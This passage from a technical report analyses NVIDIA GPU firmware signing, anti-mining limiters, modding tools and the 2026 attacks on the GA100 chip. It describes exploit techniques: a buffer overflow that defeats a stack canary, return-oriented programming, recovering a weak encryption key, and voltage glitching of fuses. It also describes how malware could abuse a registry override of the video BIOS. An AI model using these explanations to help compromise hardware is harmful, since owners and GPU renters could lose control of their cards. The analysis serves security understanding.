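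Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the handshake didn't help because the driver was genuine and carried NVIDIA's signature, so the card accepted it. A signature shows who approved software, but not whether approving it was a mistake. Attackers exploit the same gap with the signed but vulnerable bootloaders described earlier, though Microsoft can add those to Secure Boot's forbidden list. NVIDIA could only remove the download, and people already had copies of the driver, which had no expiry date.

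Smith noted that some other restrictions apparently still worked despite the mistake, including a check on the width of the card's PCIe connection. The driver also ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

NVIDIA extended the limiter to other cards in May 2021 as Lite Hash Rate (LHR), and developers of mining software gradually found ways around it. One program recovered about 70% of the full hash rate. NiceHash, a mining company, later announced a complete bypass, and TechPowerUp cited an independent test in which an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 85–88 MH/s to 117 MH/s. After Ethereum mining ended, NVIDIA removed the limiter in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes, according to Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter for RTX 30-series*.

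These bypasses used software on the host and did not require a modified video BIOS. They are weak evidence about the strength of NVIDIA's BIOS checks, because miners had an easier way to get what they wanted.

### Separate cards for miners

NVIDIA announced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP) line together with the limiter. These cards have no display outputs, which improves airflow and lets miners pack them closely together. NVIDIA also said the chips did not meet the requirements for its gaming cards, so selling them to miners would not reduce the supply for gamers.

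Smith and Cutress saw a further commercial reason for selling miners cards that can't drive a screen. After an earlier mining boom, miners had sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt sales of new ones. Cards without display output would not return to the gaming market. This was a drawback for miners, who counted on resale to recover part of their costs.

The first CMP cards also compared poorly with gaming cards for mining. NVIDIA rated the fastest of the four models it announced, the 90HX, at 86 MH/s and 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 could reach 98 MH/s at 224 watts. HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool?* reported quarterly revenue of $24 million from mining processors, compared with $3.42 billion from gaming. The CMP line is relevant here mainly because of a later model, the CMP 170HX, which uses the same GA100 chip as the A100 and which people unlocked in 2026.

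### The fake unlocker

In February 2022, a developer advertised a tool called "Nvidia RTX LHR v2 Unlocker" that would supposedly remove the limiter by modifying the card's firmware. Several news sites reported on it before anyone had tested it. HotHardware noted warning signs, including that the tool needed custom drivers from the developer and that someone had predicted on the project's GitHub page that it would turn out to be fake.

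The Nvidia RTX LHR v2 Unlocker was malware. Shilov reported in *Nvidia RTX LHR Mining Unlocker Is Malware* that the installer infected PowerShell, a standard Windows component, and did not change the hash rate. Datto's *What is Nvidia RTX-LHR v2 Unlocker and How Does it Work?* identifies it as an information stealer built largely from ready-made criminal tools. It searched for cryptocurrency wallets and took passwords, cookies and browsing history. The campaign ended within hours.

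The malicious code ran entirely on the host and did not need the GPU. The promised firmware modification was only bait for miners, who had wallets worth stealing. People who modify firmware expect a tool to ask for administrator rights and behave strangely, so they are more likely to ignore the signs of an infection.

### Changed settings and hidden code

Miners routinely rewrote the flash chips of popular graphics cards from the host computer, using free software and without exploiting any vulnerability. Malware with administrator rights could have done the same, and its changes would have survived a reinstall of the operating system.

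An attacker would have had a much harder job than the miners. Miners mostly changed numbers in tables that the card already used, and a wrong number at worst made the card crash or fail to start. An implant needs working code and a processor that will run it. The most obvious place for an implant on these cards is the option ROM, as in Heasman's 2007 rootkit, but a PC with working Secure Boot should block it there.

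Miners posted complete BIOS images on forums, and other miners wrote these to their own cards, which would have helped such an attacker. A malicious image that also increased the hash rate might have spread widely, first among miners and then among the people who bought their used cards. There seems to be no public report that anyone tried this. AMD's driver check would probably have rejected such an image, but it also rejected harmless modified images, so many miners had already disabled it.

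## How do signature checks stop modified GPU firmware, and what have modding tools got past?

A modern NVIDIA chip will not run privileged microcode without a valid NVIDIA signature. The modding tools widely reported in 2023 and 2026 mostly bypassed weaker checks in host software. They let owners run another manufacturer's signed image or raise a card's power limit. Nobody appears to have shown one of these tools running altered microcode in the chip's privileged modes.

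### Why NVIDIA began to sign firmware

NVIDIA's firmware signature checks came before Ethereum mining, so they were not a response to it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) dates the checks to the GeForce 900 series, part of the Maxwell generation, which went on sale in September 2014. Ethereum launched in July 2015. People had already mined other currencies on graphics cards, but mostly on AMD's.

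NVIDIA GPUs had Falcon processors before Maxwell, which added the signature requirement. The Tesla C2075 that Zhu and colleagues attacked was two generations older than Maxwell and already had them. TechPowerUp's description of Falcon as a security processor that NVIDIA added with Maxwell is therefore wrong about when it was introduced.

The reason most often given for signature checks is to stop counterfeiting. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* describes the checks as a measure against counterfeiters, who pass off old cards as newer models. One modder posted pictures of a card rebranded this way in *nvflashk*, a 2023 forum thread. It was a pre-Maxwell GTX 650 that identified itself as a GT 1030, a model released five years later.

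NVIDIA probably had other motives too. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, the signed code also sets up a protected region of memory for video, so it helps enforce copy protection. Signing also makes it harder for owners to remove the limits that separate a cheap card from an expensive one with the same chip.

The developers of nouveau, the open-source driver, objected because they had been writing their own microcode for NVIDIA's cards. From the GeForce 900 series on, they needed signed files from NVIDIA, which did not release those for basic graphics acceleration until early 2016. Those files did not include the microcode for power management, so nouveau could not raise the cards' clock speeds, and the cards ran far below their normal performance. NVIDIA eventually fixed this for cards from the Turing generation (2018) onwards by publishing signed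 firmware that manages power itself.

This was a real drawback, but the same restriction should stop malicious microcode like that of Zhu and colleagues, who modified nouveau's microcode.

### Three levels of privilege

A digital signature lets a chip check who approved a program. NVIDIA computes the signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and the chip checks it with the matching public key. If someone changes even one bit of the program, the check fails.

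The Linux kernel documentation describes three modes in which a Falcon can run.

| Mode | What checks the code | What the code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy Secure | The chip's own hardware | Access almost everything on the chip |
| Light Secure | A program already running in Heavy Secure mode | Use some protected features |
| Non-secure | Often a Heavy Secure program, but some chips run unsigned code | Use few or no protected features |

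The root of trust is the boot ROM, a small program built into the chip at the factory. The other checks can depend on it because nobody can rewrite it. It checks Heavy Secure programs, which check everything below them.

The host's CPU can copy a Heavy Secure program into a Falcon and have the boot ROM start it, but it cannot start Light Secure code directly. This applies even to NVIDIA's own software. On Ampere cards, one security processor needs a Light Secure program while the machine is running, and by then no Heavy Secure program is available to load it. The driver therefore interrupts a different processor, has it run a Heavy Secure program that loads the Light Secure one, and then lets it resume its normal work.

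The clearest example of a failed check comes from an older chip, the Falcon processor in the Nintendo Switch, whose graphics hardware is from the Maxwell generation. According to Switchbrew's *TSEC*, when a program jumps to memory marked as secret, the Falcon compares the code with an authentication code. It enters secure mode if the two match and halts if they don't.

That authentication code is a MAC, which is created and checked with the same secret key, so anyone who extracted the key from the chip could approve their own programs. The Ampere signatures described in the Linux kernel documentation use RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The chip needs only the public key to check them, and extracting that key would not help anyone forge a signature.

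### What happens when an Ampere card starts

The Heavy Secure program in the video BIOS is called FWSEC. It runs twice, first when the card resets and again when the driver loads:

1. After a reset, FWSEC starts on the GPU System Processor (GSP), the control processor that will later run much of the driver's work.
2. FWSEC checks the start-up microcode and loads it onto the power-management processor in Light Secure mode. That code initialises the card, and FWSEC then clears video memory.
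3. When the driver loads, it reads FWSEC from the video BIOS and passes it to the GSP again. The boot ROM checks the signature, and FWSEC sets aside a protected region of video memory.
4. The driver gives another Heavy Secure program, called Booter, to a separate security processor. The boot ROM checks that one too.
5. Booter checks the GSP's main program, GSP-RM, and starts it in Light Secure mode.

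The first two steps finish before the host's driver is involved. The last three use code that the host supplies, so an attacker who controls the host's kernel can choose what to send. Signatures limit the attacker to programs NVIDIA has signed for that processor.

GSP-RM is an attractive target because it is large and manages most of the GPU, but it ships as a file with the driver, so reinstalling the host would remove an altered copy. Code in the flash chip would survive a reinstall, but it has to pass the checks in the first two steps before it can run on a control processor.

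The two obvious weak points in the chain are the boot ROM and the signed programs. NVIDIA can't fix a boot ROM bug on chips it has already sold. An attacker who exploits a bug in a signed program gains that program's privileges, which is especially serious if the program is Heavy Secure. This is why the 2026 compromise of Heavy Secure mode on the GA100 chip is more serious than any of the modding tools below.

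### Old firmware and debug keys

A signature doesn't expire by itself, so if NVIDIA fixed a bug in FWSEC, an attacker could try to reinstall the older, vulnerable version.

Secure Boot blocks old bootloaders with its forbidden list, whereas NVIDIA's chips block old firmware with version fuses. FWSEC comes with several signatures, each 384 bytes long, and a list of the firmware versions they are for. The chip stores the lowest version it will accept in eFuses. The driver reads this number and picks the matching signature for the boot ROM to check. To block old firmware, NVIDIA can release an update that blows another fuse. Older images then have no signature for the new number, so the chip rejects them. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so even an attacker with full control of the host can't lower the number.

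A fuse blocks a vulnerable firmware version only after it has been blown. Until then, the chip will accept that version, and a company may hesitate to blow fuses on cards it has already sold because a mistake is permanent. One modder in the *nvflashk* thread said that some newer video BIOS updates do blow a fuse, but gave no evidence that others could check. Fuses can also be attacked. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, reported being able to blow arbitrary fuses on a GA100 chip by disturbing its voltage.

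NVIDIA also has separate production and debug keys, because engineers need to run unfinished code on test chips and it would be risky to sign every experiment with a key that ordinary cards accept. Some of NVIDIA's firmware files therefore contain both a debug and a production signature, and the driver chooses between them based on the chip's state. A retail card should accept only the production signature. The separation fails if someone can switch a production chip into its debug state, or if the debug key leaks and a production chip accepts it.

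### The newer design on Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA simplified the process with Hopper, the data-centre generation of 2022. The Linux kernel documentation describes a dedicated Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the card gets power. The driver no longer has to coordinate several processors. It sends the FSP one message with the location of a small program called FMC, along with a hash, a signature and a public key. The FSP checks FMC, and FMC then checks and starts GSP-RM.

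The host supplies the public key, so the FSP presumably first checks that the key is NVIDIA's, for example by comparing its hash with a value stored in the chip. Otherwise, attackers could sign their own program and send their own key with it.

The new design gives the host fewer steps to interfere with. It also removes Booter and the driver's use of FWSEC, so a bug in either would not affect the new design. Security now depends most on FMC and the FSP's code, and a single flaw in the FSP's boot ROM could undermine every later check.

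### AMD's security processor

AMD's equivalent is the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small ARM processor that checks firmware and loads it onto other parts of the chip. AMD added it to its graphics cards with the Vega generation in 2017. The check that annoyed Polaris owners in December 2016 was a separate one in AMD's Windows driver.

AMD also seems to have begun verifying the video BIOS on the chip with Vega. Owners found that Vega cards would not start with an edited image. The cheaper Vega 56 would still run the unmodified image of a Vega 64, and many owners installed it, which raised the card's power limit and memory voltage. To change individual settings, owners put an edited table in the Windows registry for the driver to use.

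Miners were still editing the video BIOSes of the later RX 5700 cards, released in 2019, but owners of RX 6000 cards again found that edited images did not work. An AMD card with a PSP therefore does not necessarily verify its whole image. The PSP might check the microcode but not all of the settings.

### Three places to put a check

There are three BIOS signature checks, and they differ greatly in how hard they are to defeat, though people often talk as if there were only one.

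| Where the check runs | When it runs | How someone can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing tool on the host | Before the tool writes an image | Patch the tool, or write to the flash chip with separate hardware |
| Driver on the host | When the driver loads | Patch the driver, if the operating system allows it |
| The GPU chip | After a reset, and when the host sends privileged microcode | Exploit a flaw in the chip or in signed code, or obtain a signing key |

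A check in the flashing tool helps prevent accidents, such as an owner choosing the wrong file, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can use a different tool. Only the check on the chip can stop malicious microcode once it is in the flash.

Protection also depends on which parts of the image the chip checks. NVIDIA began signing microcode with Maxwell, but owners of Maxwell-based GTX 900 cards went on editing power limits and voltages for years with a program called Maxwell II BIOS Tweaker and a patched flashing tool, so these chips evidently did not reject every image with altered settings. Later generations were stricter. It is unclear whether the signature checks cover the option ROM.

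### What OMGVflash and NVflashk did

On 21 August 2023, TechPowerUp reported that two new tools had broken NVIDIA's signature lock. A developer called Veii made OMGVflash, and one called Kefi or Kefinator made NVflashk. According to the article, the signature bypass worked on cards up to the RTX 20 series, so their owners could edit the BIOS. Cross-flashing, which means writing one card model's image to another, worked up to the RTX 4090.

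Both tools are patched copies of NVFlash, NVIDIA's own flashing program. TechPowerUp compared them with the original, found only a few changes to the code, and saw no malware. A patched flashing tool runs on the host and finishes before the card restarts with the new image. It can't change the boot ROM, so it should not be able to make the chip accept altered microcode unless the chip's own check is flawed.

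Kefi's description of NVflashk supports this reading. The developer had wanted to put a BIOS with a 1,000-watt power limit on an ASUS RTX 4090, but NVFlash refused because the board's ID did not match. In the *nvflashk* thread, Kefi lists the things that NVFlash seems to compare:

- the ID of the GPU chip
- the ID of the circuit board
- a combined ID for the board and the chip
- a "hierarchy" value, whose purpose Kefi did not know
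- a few smaller items of metadata

NVFlash already contained code for ignoring a mismatch, perhaps for NVIDIA and the board makers to use during development. Kefi couldn't find the command that enabled this code, so the patch forced it on. The work took a little under two hours.

Kefi warned that none of this meant the GPU would "actually boot the BIOS you decide to flash", and did not believe that NVflashk could write modified images. Tom's Hardware repeated the doubt about modified images, although its headline said that the signature lock was broken.

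The successful results in the thread are all consistent with cross-flashing. Kefi ran NVIDIA's Founders Edition image on the ASUS card, and used other images to restore a maximum voltage of 1.1 V on a revised RTX 4090 that NVIDIA had limited to 1.07 V. Another user tried two images on an ASUS RTX 3080. The score in a graphics test rose from 14,526 to 14,704 with the image from a faster ASUS model, and to 14,950 with one from Gigabyte, a gain of about 3%. The user also lost control of the card's lights and got wrong fan readings. The Gigabyte image was a standard one from the manufacturer, although the user called it "custom".

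Firmware images from another generation did not work. Kefi had written that the tool would try to put an RTX 3060 image on an RTX 4090. Kefi later explained that a card won't start with such an image, though the owner can write the old one back. Only Kefi and one other person had tried this at that point.

An anonymous commenter on OSnews said the tools removed the updater's check that an image was the correct one for the card, but left the signature check at start-up in place. The commenter also said that all cards of one generation use the same signing key, which would explain why a Gigabyte image runs on an ASUS card. The comment is weak evidence, but its explanation fits the results and is probably right.

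Cross-flashing was not entirely new, as one Tom's Hardware reader had been doing it since the GTX 10 series. The main advance was that owners could now ignore the board ID on cards where it had previously stopped them from cross-flashing.

OMGVflash is harder to judge. Veii pointed out that NVflashk failed on an RTX 2080 Ti, and posted screenshots of a cheaper version of that card rebranded as the faster one. Veii also wrote that modders could still change cards up to the 2000 series, but that going further would require control of the Falcon. Tom's Hardware quotes a list of images that OMGVflash accepts, and those named all appear to be official images with valid certificates. Veii's results therefore show that OMGVflash could change a card's identity in ways that NVflashk could not, but not that a Turing card ran an image with altered signed microcode.

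Malware with administrator rights could still use cross-flashing to write an unsuitable image that leaves a card unstable or unable to start. It could also install an older signed image with a known bug, if the version fuses did not block it. But neither tool let an attacker run their own code on the card, and a rejected image is easy to notice because the card stops working. TechPowerUp notes that most owners can recover by starting the computer with the CPU's integrated graphics and writing a good image.

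### VBIOS Vix

In October 2026, a developer called Panchovix found a way to use an edited video BIOS without writing it to the card. The project, VBIOS Vix, consists of an editor and separate loaders for Windows and Linux, and works on the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series.

TechSpot's *This mod lets Nvidia GeForce owners run a custom VBIOS without flashing* (2026) explains how the loader works. NVIDIA's Windows driver checks the registry for a replacement video BIOS every time the card starts. The loader stores the edited image there and restarts the GPU, and the GSP firmware then uses that image instead of the one in the flash chip. On Linux, the loader patches NVIDIA's open-source kernel modules to get the same result.

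The editor can change power limits, maximum voltages, clock ranges, fan settings and the protections against excessive current. Cards from the RTX 50 series get the full set of options. TechSpot reported these changes to the power limit:

| Card | Original limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 600 W | 700 W |
| RTX 4090 | 550 W | 671 W |
| RTX 5080 | 360 W | 500 W |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 185 W | 300 W |

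The developer also ran an RTX 5090 at 800 W, although the manufacturers rate its power connector for 600 W. Some of these connectors have melted even at normal settings. Tom's Hardware's *You can now modify the vBIOS on Nvidia gaming GPUs without flashing* warns that an edited image may ruin a card even without the risk of a failed write.

VBIOS Vix does not appear to alter any signed code. All the reported changes are to settings, which GSP-RM, a genuine signed program, accepts from the host. If someone added altered microcode to the replacement image, the boot ROM should still reject it, because it checks Heavy Secure programs loaded from either the flash chip or the host's memory.

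HardverFokusz.hu's *Új eszközökkel módosítható az RTX 50-es kártyák VBIOS-a* (2026) reports that the tools can't change memory timings, because the card reads those directly from the chip. The card needs working video memory early in its start-up, before the driver can supply a replacement image, so VBIOS Vix can affect only what the card reads after that.

On Windows, the change survives reboots and power cuts only because the driver finds the registry entry and reapplies the edited settings at each start. A clean reinstall of Windows removes the entry, and the card uses its original BIOS if the owner moves it to another computer. Windows' Safe Mode, which does not load NVIDIA's driver, also starts the card without the changes, so the developer recommends it for recovering from a bad edit. On Linux, the change lasts as long as the system keeps loading the patched modules.

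Malware with administrator rights could use the same registry entry. It could raise the limits that protect a card from damage, or cut the card's power until it was almost useless. The developer showed the second by lowering the minimum on an RTX A2000 to 5 watts. A defender could find the entry without examining the card.

A more speculative risk is that a malformed replacement image might let an attacker run code on the GSP, the privileged processor on the card that has to interpret this unsigned data. That would require a bug in the GSP-RM code that reads the image, and nobody seems to have reported one. The attack would still need the file on the host to return after a power cut.

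NVIDIA may close this route soon. TweakPC's *Neue Tools hebeln NVIDIAs VBIOS-Sperren aus* (2026) notes that driver updates blocked similar methods in the past, and Panchovix expects it to happen again. An attacker with administrator rights might get around a driver fix by installing an older driver, so making the card itself reject unsigned settings would be a stronger fix.

### Settings with no signature at all

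Another set of tools from October 2026 works without a video BIOS image. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026) describes gpu-unlock, a Linux kernel module that removes a speed limit on some calculations used in machine learning. NVIDIA limits these calculations to half speed on gaming cards but allows full speed on workstation cards with the same chips.

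Before NVIDIA's normal driver loads, the module changes two settings on the GPU and resets the card. On an RTX 3090 Ti, the speed of one type of matrix calculation rose from 87.5 to 157.4 trillion operations per second, a gain of 80%. Other developers adapted the module for the RTX 20 and 40 series.

The host's kernel could change these settings on the chip directly, so nobody had to defeat a signature. Olšan points out in *Odemykání GPU je zpět. Mod obnovuje uměle omezený výkon karet GeForce* that the signed BIOS is unchanged and that the new settings last only until the computer restarts. Yet they evidently survive the reset that the module triggers, so an administrator who resets a GPU between customers can't assume that every setting has returned to its original value.

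## What did the 2026 attacks on NVIDIA's GA100 chip break?

In 2026, researchers found two ways to bypass the protections on NVIDIA's GA100 chip. One uses software on the host to take control of Heavy Secure mode. The other disturbs the chip's voltage to blow fuses that NVIDIA had locked. Both are serious because the card's other security checks rely on Heavy Secure code and the fuses. But the researchers wanted to unlock disabled features on a mining card, and none of them appears to have demonstrated booting altered code from the card's flash chip.

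### Why hobbyists attacked a mining card

The CMP 170HX, a mining card released in 2021, contains the same GA100 chip as the A100, then NVIDIA's top data-centre GPU. NVIDIA left the card its very fast memory, which Ethereum mining needs, and restricted most of the rest. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Crypto Mining Processor 170HX Card Spotted with 164 MH/s Hash Rate* (2021) listed 4,480 cores, 8 GB of memory and a deliberately slow PCIe connection. With that many cores, the card uses 70 of the chip's 128 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that group its compute cores, while an A100 uses 108.

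NVIDIA also slowed some of the most useful instructions, including one that multiplies and adds in a single step. With that instruction, the card ran at only 0.39 trillion 32-bit calculations per second (TFLOP/s), about 2% of the A100's speed, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026).

The card cost about $5,000 new, according to niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*. Mining farms sold their cards after Ethereum mining ended, and King of Computer Media puts the second-hand price at $400 to $500. Anyone who could remove the restrictions would get something close to an A100 for a small fraction of the A100's price.

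At first, owners worked around the restrictions. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) describes software that avoids the slow instructions and runs 32-bit calculations more than 15 times faster. The workaround broke no security feature and left the card with 8 or 10 GB of memory, too little for large language models. niconiconi thought NVIDIA's firmware signing made a real unlock unlikely.

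### An earlier break on the Nintendo Switch

Heavy Secure mode had failed before. In *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (2021), hexkyz and SciresM describe how they and several other hackers took over the Nintendo Switch's Falcon security processor, in work that began in 2018.

The Switch used this processor to generate a secret key for the console. An unsigned program started first and loaded a signed Heavy Secure program, which then checked the unsigned one. The signed program made two mistakes:

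- It calculated a keyed hash of the unsigned program and left the result in readable memory. The attackers could alter the unsigned program, read its new hash and supply that as the expected value.
- It trusted the unsigned program's stated size. A false size made it copy too much data onto its stack, the area of memory where a program records where to return after each function.

Overwriting the return addresses let the attackers make the processor run short pieces of signed code in any order they chose. This technique, called return-oriented programming (ROP), gets around a signature check because every instruction that runs still comes from the signed program.

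Nintendo had released newer versions of the program, but the attackers loaded the original, whose signature was still valid. They then studied the signature check from inside Heavy Secure mode and found a flaw that revealed one of the two unknowns the check depended on. The other was an undocumented hashing method, which SciresM set out to reconstruct so that they could sign their own code.

Taking over the processor did not make the attack persistent, however. hexkyz and SciresM explain that the Falcon stays halted at power-up until the host loads code onto it, so an attacker would have to repeat the exploit at every start. On the Switch, Heavy Secure code could bypass the chip's equivalent of an IOMMU. The same bypass should not be possible from a graphics card, because a PC's IOMMU is part of the host.

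### Pry's attack on a signed loader

In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, a paper on the Falcon security processor in the CMP 170HX. King of Computer Media summarises the attack in some detail. Kate, who later found the fuse glitch, credits Pry's research as a starting point.

Pry's attack resembles the one on the Switch. The host sends the Falcon a loader that NVIDIA has signed, and the loader runs in Heavy Secure mode. To keep out unsigned code, the loader checks the signature of a Light Secure program. It copies the signature from the host's memory by DMA, using a length supplied by the host, and never checks that the data will fit. An attacker can therefore overflow the loader's memory during the signature check.

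The loader had a standard defence against overflows, called a stack canary. A program places a known value, the canary, next to the return address and compares it with a reference copy before returning. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, so the two values no longer match and the program stops. But on the Falcon, the reference copy was in ordinary writable memory, where the same overflow could reach it. Pry overwrote everything with one repeated value, so the canary and its reference copy still matched.

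The mistake was easy to miss because a DMA copy appears in the Falcon's code as a few writes to control registers, which tools that search programs for unsafe copying don't detect. Heavy Secure mode hides the processor's memory from the host, but this gave little protection because the loader behaves identically every time. Pry built a simulator, ran the loader in it and worked out what the memory would contain when the overflow happened.

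Pry used Heavy Secure privileges to change the chip's permissions so that the host could write to its fuse override registers. An override changes the value that the rest of the chip uses without changing the fuse itself. Software on the host could then raise the card's speed, memory and PCIe limits.

The attacker needs enough control of the host to load code onto a Falcon, which normally means kernel-level access. They don't need a signing key or debug connection, and they don't have to open the card.

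King of Computer Media reports that neither a reset nor a driver reinstall clears the overrides, because they are in a part of the chip that stays powered. It also says the owner has to run the exploit only once. But the owner would probably have to run it again if the card lost power completely, since registers normally lose their contents without electricity. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

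The same report is unreliable on performance. It says that 32-bit speed rose from 0.39 to 94 TFLOP/s, "approximately 31 times", but 94 is about 241 times 0.39. The factor of 31 is more believable because it gives about 12.1 TFLOP/s, just under the theoretical maximum of 12.6 for 70 SMs. The figure of 94 may be for the chip's separate matrix units, which are much faster. The description of the flaw is detailed enough that it is probably accurate, but the claim about resets comes from this report alone and deserves some caution.

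### The cmpunlocker tool

By August, owners could download cmpunlocker, a tool that did the unlocking for them. It raised the 8 GB model's memory to 64 GB and the 10 GB model's to 40 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* describes the tool as purely software-based.

Unlocked cards soon spread beyond a few enthusiasts. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a user posted benchmarks of eight rented cards, each unlocked to 64 GB. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reported that cards once available for $100 to $200 were listed at $1,200 to $2,000, and that buyers had no guarantee a card would unlock fully or run reliably.

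### Krohn's FACEB13D exploit

Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, presented another software attack at a conference in Darmstadt in September. The attack began with a weakness in how NVIDIA encrypts its firmware.

NVIDIA ships a production copy and a test copy of each GA100 firmware program. It signs the two copies separately and encrypts each with its own key, which stops people from reading the code.

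The test copies used a weak form of encryption in which identical blocks of data always produce identical encrypted blocks. Many sections of the code ended in a run of zeros, so the same pattern kept appearing in the encrypted files. Krohn's team therefore knew what encrypted zeros looked like and could use them to test possible keys, and the correct key was very easy to guess.

The team could then read the test copy of a loader called "booter_load". They found an overflow in it and built a ROP chain from its code.

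The guessed key was useful because the test and production copies are presumably almost the same program, so reading one reveals bugs in the other. The key does not let anyone sign firmware.

Krohn's loader appears to be Booter, which checks GSP-RM when the driver loads. Pry's loader does a similar job, so the two attacks may well exploit the same flaw. If so, they need the same access and give the attacker the same privileges. Krohn's abstract gives no results for resets or power cuts.

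### Kate's fuse glitch

In November, Kate published a physical attack on the fuses. It uses voltage glitching, which means briefly disturbing a chip's power supply at a chosen moment so that the chip makes a mistake. Antipov (2026) notes in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA* that researchers had already used similar attacks on Intel processors.

The GA100 has 16,384 fuses. Antipov explains that a well-timed glitch when the card starts can make the fuse controller misread its own protection settings and then accept new values it should reject. Kate lists other effects of a bad glitch, including the chip reading every fuse as zero.

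The attacker needs physical access to the card to solder wires to the board and attach a small circuit. The circuit costs about $8 to $10, according to Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*. The right moment to attack differs from chip to chip, so finding it can take one to 48 hours of repeated restarts. The changes are permanent, and a mistake can ruin the card.

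Of the ten 8 GB cards Kate tested, nine had 80 GB of working memory and one had 64 GB. The cards also had about 120 to 126 working SMs, more than NVIDIA enables on a retail A100. In a 16-bit (FP16) arithmetic test, an unlocked card reached 85.9 TFLOP/s, compared with 72.5 for the A100. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim that the card beats an A100 rests on this one benchmark. The result is believable, though, because the tested card had 124 active SMs, 15% more than an A100, and was 18% faster.

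Kate also criticises the design of the fuses. Blowing a fuse is permanent, so in a secure design it should only ever add a restriction. On NVIDIA's chips, blowing certain fuses removes restrictions, so someone can still loosen the settings on a locked card.

### Do fuses or firmware impose the limits?

NVIDIA seems to have used both fuses and firmware to limit the CMP 170HX, although the sources disagree. King of Computer Media says that NVIDIA set the limits with fuses, while Tom's Hardware says that NVIDIA disabled the memory through firmware. Krohn also attributes the limits on speed and memory to the firmware, based on an experiment in which the team wrote several CMP 170HX BIOS images to an engineering sample of the A100. Presumably, the sample became restricted too. This is good evidence that firmware can impose the limits by itself, but it doesn't rule out that the fuses in an actual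 mining card also impose some.

Software alone removed the slowdown of certain instructions and most of the memory limit. It also raised the PCIe connection from Gen 1 to Gen 2, but Pry could not reach Gen 3. Kate restored Gen 4 after changing the fuses. Re-enabling the disabled SMs also seems to require a fuse change. Krohn reported a top speed of 200 TFLOP/s, about what 70 SMs should reach, given that NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 TFLOP/s with 108 SMs.

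One explanation that fits all of this is that the fuses record the limits and signed firmware applies many of them, while a few fuses act on the hardware directly. An attacker in Heavy Secure mode can interfere with the limits that firmware applies, but not necessarily with those the fuses impose directly.

The memory figures also make sense once one separates the two models of the card:

| Model | Software unlock | After the fuse glitch |
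|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine cards, 64 GB on one |
| 10 GB | 40 GB | No test found, but Kate gives the installed memory as about 40 GB |

Ernicke says in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that the 8 GB model has five 16 GB stacks of memory, 80 GB in total. Software that reaches 64 GB is therefore probably using four of them. Krohn described 64 GB as all the "usable" memory, which was true of the software method but not of the hardware.

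In King of Computer Media's account of Pry's paper, a 10 GB card reaches 80 GB, which doesn't fit the other figures. Pry reportedly wrote different data to every address and read it back, which is a good way to rule out the same memory appearing at two addresses. Some 10 GB cards may have larger memory chips, or King of Computer Media may have confused the two models. The evidence better supports 40 GB for most 10 GB cards.

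The report also says the original PCIe connection had one lane, but TechPowerUp and the forum benchmark list four. Four is almost certainly right, because King of Computer Media itself writes that the board lacks parts for 12 of the 16 lanes.

### What each attack leaves behind

The table combines the reported results with the most likely outcome where nobody has published a test.

| | Pry | Krohn | Kate |
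|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control of the host | Control of the host | Physical access, soldering |
| What the attacker gains | Heavy Secure mode, then fuse overrides | Heavy Secure mode | The ability to blow fuses |
| After a driver reload | Overrides remain | Not reported | Blown fuses remain |
| After a reset | Overrides remain | Not reported | Blown fuses remain |
| After full power removal | Overrides probably disappear | Changes probably disappear | Blown fuses remain |

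The last three rows are about settings. Pry's code briefly takes control of a Falcon, changes some registers and is then no longer needed. None of the accounts describes malicious code that stays on the processor, and resetting the Falcon would presumably remove any such code.

If the report about resets is right, someone who rents out GPUs can't rely on a reset or a fresh driver to undo a previous customer's setting overrides, and would have to turn off the power completely. Turning off the power would not undo blown fuses, which stay with the card when it is sold. A buyer might notice something odd, since NVIDIA's tools listed Kate's unlocked cards as "NVIDIA Graphics Device" instead of A100.

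### Can altered code now start from the flash chip?

Pry's attack alone does not make this possible, because it exploits a loader that the host sends to a card that has already started. The Heavy Secure code in the flash chip runs earlier, after the GPU's boot ROM has checked its signature. Neither Pry nor Krohn is reported to have broken the boot ROM or obtained a signing key. If an attacker rewrote the signed microcode in the flash chip, the card should reject it at the next start.

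The software attack might help indirectly in one way. The card repeats part of its start-up sequence after a reset, and Pry's overrides reportedly stay in place while it does. If an override could relax a signature check, altered code might run after a reset, at least until the card next loses power. The published overrides concern speed, memory and PCIe, and nobody seems to have shown one that affects signature checks.

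Kate's attack is harder to judge because two accounts of it differ. Leong writes that the glitch temporarily bypasses both secure boot and the locks on the fuses. Kate's own summary makes only the narrower claim that the attack can blow arbitrary fuses. Leong may be describing the misread protection settings loosely.

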